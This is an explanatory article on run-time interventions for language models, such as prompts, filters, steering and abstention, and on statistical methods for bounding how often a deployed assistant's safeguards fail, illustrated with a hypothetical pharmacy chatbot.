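# Changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it, and bounding how often the change fails

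## What can be changed about a language model without retraining it, and what counts as an error?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. But an answer also depends on the text the model reads, the intermediate numbers it produces along the way, the rule for picking each word, and any checks applied to the finished answer before it reaches the user. The operator, meaning the company or person running the model for others, can change all of these without changing the weights. An intervention is any such change to a deployed system that alters the model's outputs. Interventions sometimes fail, and an operator who depends on one needs to know how often.

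### From prompt to answer

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe eight steps from a typed question to a finished answer.

Software first assembles the full prompt. The prompt begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on the assistant's role and rules, which the customer normally never sees. Any earlier turns of the conversation come next, and then the customer's question. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 or 1,024 numbers in the textbook's example).

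The embeddings pass through the layers of the network. The network keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how every layer changes the list by adding to these numbers. One addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and another from a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The numbers are called activations, and they are computed anew for every request, while the weights stay the same for every customer.

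After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a simplified example from an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin allow only four tokens to follow "So long and thanks for". Softmax turns the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

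The software then picks a token. Always picking the most probable one gives the same, rather repetitive text every time, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. Lowering it favours the most probable tokens, and raising it evens out the probabilities. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four tokens are almost equally probable. The software appends the chosen token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

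A language model writes an answer by randomly sampling one token at a time, so the same question may get a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. This process does not change the weights. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, and its effect ends with the conversation.

### Where an operator can intervene

The pharmacy does not want its assistant to give personal dosing advice. It could act on the ibuprofen question at any of eight places.

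1. The prompt. Staff can add a line to the system prompt that sends dosing questions to a pharmacist, or include a few examples of good answers.
2. The input filter. A small classifier, or a second language model, inspects the request before the assistant answers and turns it away if it looks like an attack or falls under a forbidden topic.
3. The activations. While the network runs, extra code adds a list of numbers to the activations at some layer, or transforms them in another way, to push the computation toward caution. The usual name for this is activation steering.
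4. Token sampling. Just before each draw, code adjusts the scores so that a continuation such as a number of milligrams becomes less probable.
5. Choice among candidates. The assistant writes several complete answers, a scoring model ranks them, and the customer gets only the winner.
6. The output filter. This works like the input filter but inspects the finished answer.
7. Deletion of claims. Software splits the answer into separate statements and removes the ones it has too little support for. The customer might keep the general warning about the two medicines and lose a doubtful figure.
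8. Abstention. The system declines to answer, or hands the question to a human pharmacist or another model.

An input-side intervention changes what the model reads, as a prompt does, or checks a request before the model answers it, as an input filter does. An output-side intervention changes how output is sampled, selected, edited, blocked or withheld. When an input filter rejects a request, the customer sees a refusal, much as with abstention, but the filter is still an input-side intervention because it acts before the model answers.

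*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides methods that act on a model's output into those that modify next-token probabilities and those that sample complete responses and select one. Selection returns only responses that the unmodified model wrote, whereas modifying the probabilities can produce text that the unmodified model would almost never have written.

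Activation steering changes the computation between the prompt and the drawing of tokens, leaving the prompt and the drawing rule as they were. *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts controls in nearly this way, into input, structural, state and output controls. Structural controls alter the weights and so fall outside the definition of an intervention, while state controls act on activations. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead groups steering with token sampling, since both happen while the model is generating. That grouping is fair as to timing, but it hides a practical difference in access. Adjusting the draw requires the model's output scores, while steering requires access to the model's internals.

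### Why not retrain?

Retraining a model toward human preferences takes a long time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People write example answers for the network to imitate, and annotators compare pairs of its outputs. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights toward answers with a high predicted preference, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. By contrast, editing a system prompt takes minutes, and so does undoing the edit. Some run-time methods are also adjustable. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents one that lets an operator change the balance between safety and usefulness after deployment.

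Pan and colleagues add that retraining can overwrite knowledge the model already had, whereas most interventions leave that knowledge largely intact. They also concede that newer techniques have cut computing costs by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. The cost argument against retraining is therefore weaker than it used to be, and now rests mostly on the labelled data that retraining needs.

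Operators often cannot retrain a model themselves. Many models are reachable only through an API, a service that takes text in and sends text back, and retraining is possible only if the provider sells it. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the common training methods need the weights, and that some run-time methods need the token scores, which may also be unavailable for closed models. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API for Anthropic's Claude has no setting that returns token probabilities, and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. An operator in that position cannot steer activations and can do little about sampling, but can still use prompts, filters, choice among candidates, deletion and abstention.

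None of these interventions removes anything from the model, so dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the operator's additions. The interventions also can't give the model an ability it lacks, and the methods in the survey require a model capable enough to respond to them. They save training time, but a filter or an extra candidate adds time to every request. Changing activations can disturb tasks the operator didn't mean to change. Since most of these methods use few examples, they may generalise poorly to requests unlike those examples, especially attacks.

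*EnchTable* (2025) argues that run-time approaches lack fine-grained control because they do not alter the weights. This is doubtful as a general claim, because it rests on tests of two methods, one that restricts token choice and one that adds a fixed safety reminder, and because Pan and colleagues say that methods that act during generation do offer fine-grained control.

A more serious limit is that these layers catch a good deal, but nobody can put an upper bound on how much they miss. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes industrial practice as stacking several of them, with assurances that are mainly empirical. To set an upper bound, an operator first has to define what counts as an error.

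### Loss, risk and the two kinds of error

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) distinguish between loss and risk. A loss is a score for how bad one output is, usually between 0 and 1. A risk summarises the loss over all the cases the system will handle, most often as an average.

The ten outputs below are invented. A judge (a model or person that labels outputs) has given each one a loss, from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous personal advice. The last column is a filter's estimate of how likely each output is to break the pharmacy's rule. The filter did not have access to the judge's losses.

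| | What the assistant wrote | Loss | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the shop's opening hours | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Explains what ibuprofen is for | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Refers the customer to a pharmacist | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Quotes the maximum daily dose from the leaflet | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Lists common side effects | 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Tells a customer to double up after a missed dose | 1.0 | 0.90 |
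| 7 | Explains how to store insulin | 0 | 0.15 |
| 8 | Works out a dose from the customer's weight | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 9 | Hints that a customer could skip a tablet | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Warns against mixing two medicines | 0 | 0.45 |

Each row gives the loss for one output, and the risk summarises the whole column. The losses add up to 2.5, so the average is 0.25. The median is 0, which makes the assistant look faultless, while the average over the worst fifth of outputs is an alarming 0.9. All three are legitimate summaries, and an operator has to pick one before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Other measures compare groups of users. If outputs 6, 8 and 9 had all gone to customers writing in a second language, the average would not show it. Ten outputs give only an estimate of the risk, which covers every case the assistant will meet.

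If the pharmacy treats any loss of 0.5 or more as a violation, outputs 6, 8 and 9 are violations and the other seven are acceptable. A filter makes an error when it lets through an unwanted request or output (a missed violation) or stops an acceptable one (a false block).

Suppose the filter blocks everything with a score of 0.6 or higher. It stops outputs 6 and 8, misses output 9, and blocks nothing acceptable. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches output 9, but it also blocks the leaflet's maximum dose and the warning about mixing medicines. No threshold avoids both errors, because the filter gave output 9 a lower score than the acceptable outputs 4 and 10. Lowering the threshold can never increase the number of missed violations or reduce the number of false blocks. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the pharmacy would need a filter that ranks the outputs better.

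Error rates also depend on what the operator divides by. At a threshold of 0.6, the filter misses one in three violations, and these misses make up one in ten of all outputs. Both figures are correct, but when violations are rare, the second is much smaller than the first.

The two errors seldom do equal harm. Jawad and colleagues argue that a missed attack can expose the system behind the filter, whereas a false block mainly makes the assistant less useful. They therefore cap the missed-attack rate and let through as much harmless traffic as they can within that limit, rather than minimising the total number of errors. This seems right for filters against attacks but does not apply everywhere, since a customer who never receives output 10 may go on to mix the two medicines. Any limit on misses also needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, because a filter that blocks every output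 never misses a violation.

### What a guarantee refers to

With the threshold at 0.35, the filter misses none of the three violations in the table. This is weak evidence that it will miss none next month, because three cases are very few and the pharmacy used those same cases to choose the threshold.

A calibration set is a collection of labelled cases that the operator uses only to set or test an intervention. If staff had already used the cases to write the system prompt, the prompt might fit the quirks of those cases, and the error rate on them would then be lower than on new cases. Jawad and colleagues therefore split their data into one part for writing prompts, another for certifying and selecting them, and a third for a final check.

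Calibration cases are informative only if future cases resemble them. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and future cases together is equally likely. This is a little weaker than independence. The cards in a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since the ace of spades cannot turn up twice. For their basic method, Zollo and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same distribution that the model will face in use. Questions from February, when customers ask about colds, will not be exchangeable with questions from July, when they ask about sunburn. Such a difference between the calibration cases and the cases met in use is called a distribution shift.

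The target risk, α, is the highest risk the operator is willing to accept in the assistant's outputs. The failure probability, δ, is the chance that an unlucky draw of the calibration sample makes the guarantee false, so that the true risk exceeds α. If a hundred pharmacies ran the same assistant, each with its own random calibration set and with δ at 5 percent, then on average no more than about five would end up with a setting whose true risk exceeds α. Those pharmacies could not tell this from their own calibration data.

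A certificate is a statement that the risk lies below the target, together with the assumptions behind it. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that wants to be 95 percent sure that at least 92.5 percent of its chatbot's answers score below 0.05 for toxicity. Here α is 0.05 and δ is 5 percent. The risk is the toxicity score that separates the worst 7.5 percent of answers from the rest, not the average score, so the certificate would not limit how toxic those worst answers could be.

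## How can a finite set of tests bound an error rate?

Suppose the pharmacy has settled on a final system prompt, filter and temperature for its assistant. Staff draw 300 customer questions at random and run each one through the assistant, and a judge marks every answer as acceptable or as a violation. The judge finds no violations. The true failure rate p, over all the questions customers will ask, is still unknown. The result makes large values of p implausible, though it doesn't prove that p is zero, and standard statistical methods give an upper limit on the plausible values.

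### Three hundred tests without a failure

If p were 5 percent, 300 acceptable answers in a row would turn up about twice in ten million attempts. If p were 0.5 percent, they would turn up in 22 percent of attempts, which is nothing remarkable. Somewhere in between lies the value of p at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5 percent. An operator who accepts a failure probability (δ) of 5 percent can rule out everything above that value, which is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For n tests without a failure, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives it as

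upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With n = 300 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.99 percent. At 95 percent confidence, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

When the tests turn up failures, say k of them, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is δ. There is no simple formula, but any statistics package computes it. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates the bound at 90 percent confidence. For 300 tests it is 0.8 percent with no failures, 1.3 percent with one, 3.1 percent with five and 5.1 percent with ten. Ten failures in 300 is an observed rate of 3.3 percent, and the bound is almost two percentage points higher to allow for sampling error.

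Clopper–Pearson applies only to pass-or-fail results, and many judges give graded losses such as 0.1 or 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state it in this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true average loss ≤ observed average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 300 tests with no loss, Hoeffding's margin is 7.1 percent, so the same results support a bound of either 1.0 percent or 7.1 percent, depending on the formula. Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ. It has to be wide enough for losses that are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and it stays that wide even when every observed loss is 0.

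Both bounds assume independent tests, and staff can break this assumption without noticing. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns about test documents that share an author or derive from related prompts. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions contain much less information than 300 separate questions. Staff also have to set the number of tests in advance. If they keep testing until the result looks good, they need a different method, such as the betting method described later. The 95 percent refers to how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repeated audits, not to the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 1 percent of the time.

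### Rare harms

Certifying a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* calculates that a rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, certifying 0.1 percent takes about 4,700 tests. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million tests for the same 0.1 percent.

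Even a 0.1 percent bound allows a thousand violations a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at this volume, a harm with a probability of one in a million would occur once a day on average. No number of clean tests can show that a behaviour never happens, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat claims of absence as claims that the rate is below a chosen threshold, and test whether it is.

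The obvious response is to get more information from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace the pass-or-fail result with an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refused in testing may still produce that behaviour one time in a thousand. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect the points to fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among ten or a hundred times as many queries.

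This method worked fairly well on the data tested. When 900 test queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000 later ones, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. The test queries and the later queries always came from the same source.

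Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast that random sampling does not guarantee. The tail must stay close to a straight line out to the size of the deployment, and the test set must already contain the kinds of query that will produce the worst results. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred, and a line fitted to the other prompts will not account for them. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated how likely each of the eleven models they tried was to begin its answer with an offensive word. Such a forecast is useful for spotting trouble early, but it has no δ and can't replace a bound.

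Other methods make the rare event more common during testing. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations to make it more harmful, sample answers from the steered model, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the steered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a single query, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition would. The result is an estimate, not an upper bound, and it will usually be too low if the steered model seldom produces some kind of harm that the original produces.

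*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, the researchers find the most severe tenth of responses, then the most severe tenth of responses to prompts like the ones that produced those, and multiply the fractions. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution that the researchers built from another model's token embeddings, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

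### Why the best of twenty settings needs a wider margin

So far the pharmacy has tested one version of its assistant. In practice, staff will try several filter thresholds or prompts and keep whichever does best. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

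Suppose 20 settings each have a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent, and each is given its own 300 tests. Any one setting has a 4.9 percent chance of passing all its tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63 percent. If staff then pick that setting and apply the formula for a single system, they will report a bound of 0.99 percent, which is below the true rate. Choosing the setting this way therefore gives a false bound 63 percent of the time, although the formula is meant to do so at most 5 percent of the time.

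Testing more settings raises the chance that at least one error bound fails. Running all the settings on the same 300 questions correlates their results, which usually reduces this effect, but the reduction is not guaranteed. The standard solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed failure probability by the number of settings. The chance that at least one of 20 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each has a failure probability of 0.25 percent, the total cannot exceed 5 percent. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes, this argument does not need the tests to be independent, so all 20 settings can share the same questions.

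With δ at 0.25 percent, 300 clean tests give a bound of 2.0 percent instead of 1.0 percent. This is a modest increase for being able to choose among 20 settings, and the bound rises slowly as settings are added, reaching 2.2 percent with 40. *ShiftGuard* considers a larger case, with 315 candidate rules for accepting an image classifier's output. Certifying an error rate of at most 5 percent then takes at least 171 accepted cases without an error, compared with 59 for a single rule.

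### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this into a general recipe for choosing a setting. The operator fixes the target risk α, the failure probability δ and a finite list of settings before looking at the calibration results. The recipe then has four steps.

1. For each setting, write down the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. The aim is to reject this hypothesis.
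2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis, meaning the probability of results at least as good as those observed if the risk were really at α. For pass-or-fail tests this is the binomial probability of k or fewer failures.
3. Apply a correction that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ.
4. Choose any setting whose hypothesis fell.

In step 4, the operator may use the same data to pick the most helpful or cheapest certified setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting is safe, so the chosen one is safe however the operator picks it.

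Suppose the pharmacy tries 20 filter thresholds, from 0.05 to 1.00, on the same 300 questions. Lower thresholds are stricter. A failure is a violation that gets past the filter to the customer, and the target failure rate is 2 percent. The failure counts below are invented, and the p-values are calculated from them.

| Threshold | Failures in 300 | p-value | Bonferroni (p-value up to 0.0025) | Fixed sequence (p-value up to 0.05, in order) |
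|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 | certified | certified |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.002 | certified | certified |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.017 | rejected | certified |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.060 | rejected | rejected, testing stops |

Bonferroni divides the 5 percent among all 20 thresholds, so only those with a perfect record pass. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full 5 percent at every step. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, here from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first one that fails. This is valid because it can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. The pharmacy can now use 0.15, which blocks fewer acceptable answers than 0.10.

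The order of testing matters a great deal, because if an unpromising setting comes first and fails, testing ends with nothing certified. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest setting aside some data to learn a good order, or starting at several points and dividing δ among them. They also describe a more general scheme in which each certified setting's share of δ goes to its neighbours.

For graded losses, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value replaces the binomial one. It is the smaller of two numbers, one from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and the other equal to the binomial probability multiplied by e (about 2.7).

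*Learn then Test* does not require the risk to fall steadily as a setting becomes stricter. Each setting can be a combination of a prompt, a temperature and a steering strength, or just a prompt. Zollo and colleagues apply the method to a list of candidate prompts. Sometimes no setting passes, and the operator gets no certificate.

### Conformal risk control

Many interventions do have a single dial, such as a filter's threshold, that never lets through more violations as it becomes stricter. For such cases Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler rule. Write λ for the position of the dial, with larger values more cautious. Every case must have a loss that never increases as λ grows and never exceeds some maximum B, and the most cautious position must keep the loss within α. The operator then picks the smallest λ that satisfies

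(n / (n + 1)) × average calibration loss at λ + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

When each loss is 0 or 1, this reduces to (failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration cases and α at 5 percent, the operator takes the least cautious position with at most 49 failures, because (49 + 1) / 1,000 is 5 percent. This is equivalent to adding the next customer to the calibration set and counting that customer as a failure.

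The proof starts with someone who knows the losses on all 1,000 cases, the 999 calibration cases and the next one. That person could find the ideal λ, which is the smallest λ at which the average loss is at most 5 percent. It depends on which cases are in the set but not on their order. Since the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at the ideal λ is the average, which is at most 5 percent. The operator doesn't know the next loss and assumes the worst value, B. The λ the operator chooses is therefore at least as large as the ideal one, and because losses never rise with λ, the expected loss stays at or below 5 percent.

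The argument requires only that the data be exchangeable. If the cases are also independent, the losses are never negative, and a mild condition on sudden jumps in the loss holds, then the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which here is 4.8 percent, so the upper bound is close to tight.

The guarantee requires a loss that falls steadily, though. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that doesn't, for which the rule gives an expected loss as close to B as one likes, whatever the target. The pharmacy could face this problem if it counted false blocks in the same loss as missed violations, or turned up a steering strength until the answers stopped making sense. One way to restore the guarantee is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that position or any more cautious one, but this can force the dial very far if the original loss rises steeply. *Conformal Risk Control for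 Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a steadily falling loss matters because it makes the algorithm stable, meaning that its choice responds in a controlled way when one case is added to the data. Stability alone is enough for a guarantee, so other kinds of loss can be used if the algorithm is still stable.

### Two guarantees under one name

Conformal risk control bounds the expected loss, but doesn't guarantee that the failure rate for any particular calibration set stays below the bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. In the example of many pharmacies, each with its own 999 cases, the true failure rates average at most 5 percent. But if the filter's scores are continuous, the rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and nearly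 half of the pharmacies have rates above 5 percent. Under Learn then Test with δ at 5 percent, no more than about one pharmacy in 20 would exceed 5 percent.

With 999 cases and a 5 percent target, conformal risk control allows 49 failures, while a single binomial test at 95 percent confidence allows 38. The gap is larger with small samples. If no cases fail, conformal risk control requires 19 cases to meet the 5 percent target, while Clopper–Pearson requires 59.

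A company that runs hundreds of separately calibrated assistants might reasonably care about their average error rate. A pharmacy with one assistant and one calibration set has more reason to want the high-probability bound, because its results depend on the single calibration set it happened to draw.

Papers use the name "conformal risk control" for different guarantees, so readers have to check which one a paper gives. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses it for a method that keeps the risk below α with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the guarantee of Learn then Test as defined above. A guarantee stated with both α and δ is normally a high-probability one, while a guarantee stated with only α is probably an average over calibration sets.

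### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality gave 7.1 percent for 300 perfect answers because it ignores how little the losses vary. Maurer and Pontil prove a bound that measures the variation in the sample. Such bounds go by the name empirical Bernstein, and theirs is

true average loss ≤ observed average loss + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the observed losses. When V is zero the square root vanishes, and the 300 perfect answers yield a bound of 2.9 percent. The last term shrinks in proportion to n and not to its square root, so 3,000 perfect answers yield 0.29 percent, against 2.2 percent for Hoeffding. When losses vary widely or the sample is small, the extra term can make empirical Bernstein the looser bound. Kotte calculates that at 90 percent confidence, Hoeffding always does better with fewer than 35 cases.

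### Testing by betting

An approach that often does even better treats the tests as rounds of a gambling game. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), the statistician bets against a claim about the average loss. If the claim is true, the bets break even on average, so a large gain is evidence that the claim is false.

Let the claim be that the assistant's risk is at least 5 percent. The pharmacy starts with one unit of money, and after each test multiplies it by

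1 + κ × (0.05 − loss)

where κ is the size of the bet, which staff must choose before seeing the result. With κ = 0.5, an acceptable answer multiplies the money by 1.025, and a violation with loss 1 multiplies it by 0.525. If the true failure rate is exactly 5 percent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if the rate is higher, the pharmacy loses money on average.

According to Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts such a game with one unit and has no advantage has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ units. If every player stopped on reaching 20 units, their average wealth still could not exceed 1, so at most one player in 20 could reach 20. The pharmacy can therefore reject the claim with 95 percent confidence once its money reaches 20 units.

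At κ = 0.5 this takes 122 acceptable answers in a row. One violation sets the pharmacy back by about 26 acceptable answers, so it then needs 149 tests in total. If it staked everything each time, with κ at about 1.05, the money would reach 20 after 59 acceptable answers in a row, the same number that Clopper–Pearson requires, but a single violation would lose it all. Good strategies adjust κ as the results come in, using only past results. To get an interval for the average loss rather than test a single value, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas play a separate game against every possible value. The interval contains the values against which the money has not reached 20.

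Clopper–Pearson needs only 93 tests when there is one failure, so the cautious gambler needs noticeably more tests for pass-or-fail results. However, the betting method also handles graded losses, and it lets the pharmacy check its wealth after every test and stop whenever it likes. Ordinary intervals don't allow this kind of stopping. *CELEUS* (2026) explains that if an evaluator keeps updating a 95 percent interval and stops once it looks narrow enough, the interval may no longer have 95 percent coverage. It fixes this with a betting method and also chooses informative test cases. Together, the two reached the desired precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer evaluated cases than the alternatives. Betting is also attractive for monitoring a system after launch, because the results can be checked at any time.

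*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting, so better betting strategies can improve on them. Kotte compared the three on 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, with tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. For targets stricter than 20 percent, Kotte certified 51 combinations with Hoeffding, 72 with empirical Bernstein and 80 with betting, but most combinations could not be certified with any of the three bounds. On the harder tasks, the models' error rates were far above the strict targets, and no bound can certify such a system unless the system declines to answer some of the questions.

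### Tails, groups and single users

All of these bounds are on the average loss. To limit how bad the worst answers are, Zollo and colleagues also bound risk measures from finance. Value at risk at level β is the smallest value such that at least a share β of the cases have a loss at or below it. Conditional value at risk is the average loss of the cases above that value. For the ten outputs in the pharmacy's table, at β = 0.8, the value at risk is 0.6 and the conditional value at risk is 0.9, the average loss of the two worst outputs.

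An operator can sometimes bound a value at risk by counting failures. For the toxicity certificate described earlier, the operator can treat every answer that scores above 0.05 as a failure and use Clopper–Pearson to check that the failure rate is at most 7.5 percent. Thirty-nine tests without a failure are enough at 95 percent confidence. Conditional value at risk is harder to bound because it depends on how bad the worst answers are. Zollo and colleagues compute an upper bound on the whole curve of losses, from the mildest to the most severe, and calculate the tail average from that bound. Only the tail cases give direct information about that average, and the worst 1 percent of a sample of 300 is three answers.

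Neither kind of measure gives a guarantee for a particular group, such as customers who write in a second language. Statisticians call a guarantee over the whole mixture of cases marginal, and one that holds within a group or for a given input conditional. An operator can get a guarantee for each group by testing it separately, but this takes more tests. Certifying an error rate of at most 1 percent for the whole customer base takes 299 clean tests. Certifying it for each of ten groups at once, with a Bonferroni correction, takes 528 clean tests per group, or 5,280 in total. The operator also has to define the groups beforehand and be able to tell which group each customer belongs to.

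Testing group by group cannot bound the error rate for each individual user or question, because a new one has no tests of its own. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model gave only its most probable answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A certificate based on one answer per question therefore bounds the average error rate for customers who ask once, but not the chance that someone who keeps asking the same question will eventually get a harmful answer.

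## How does a prompt change behaviour, and can a prompt be chosen with a guaranteed error rate?

A filter threshold is a number, so the pharmacy can test thresholds in order, from strict to lenient. Prompts have no such order, and staff could write an unlimited number of them. An operator can still certify a prompt, but first has to find one worth certifying, and a careless search can invalidate the certificate.

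### How a prompt acts on the next token

A language model computes the probability of each token given all the text before it. If s is the prompt, x is the customer's question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of that answer is

P(y₁ | s, x) × P(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | s, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so one added line can shift every word of the answer.

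A system prompt works because models learn in training to continue instructions with text that complies with them. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero. As long as the software samples from the full distribution, an instruction not to give dosing advice can make such advice rare but can't rule it out.

Worked examples act in a similar way. If the prompt contains three dosing questions, each followed by a referral to a pharmacist, then a referral becomes the most likely response to a fourth dosing question. The effect depends on details that staff may not think about. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the choice and order of examples, the definition of the labels and the phrasing of the prompt.

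An operator can also ask the model to reason before it answers. The model then writes intermediate steps, which become part of the text its final answer depends on. Many models reason without being asked, which makes it hard to measure how much this helps. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared asking models to answer without reasoning with forcing them to do so. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was higher when the researchers only asked, by an average of 8, 18, 7 or 13 percentage points depending on which of four wordings they used.

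Finally, software can look up relevant documents and paste them into the prompt, so the model can copy a maximum dose from the leaflet instead of relying on its weights. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD chip. On average, the programs used 4 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity, and 16 percent when the prompt included passages from technical manuals.

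### Programs that write prompts

Prompt optimisers automate the trial and error of writing a prompt. They propose candidates, score them on labelled examples, and use the scores to decide what to try next. One of the standard tools, MIPROv2, searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) explains that MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks the next combination to test based on the scores so far.

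GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues built, makes more use of language. A score of 0 gives little information about what went wrong, but the model's own reasoning or a compiler's error message often gives a lot.

1. Split the labelled examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on every selection example.
2. Pick one prompt from the pool of candidates as a parent. At the start, the pool contains only the starting prompt.
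3. Run the parent on a small batch of feedback examples, and record the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any written comments from the grader.
4. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher than the parent's, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
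6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

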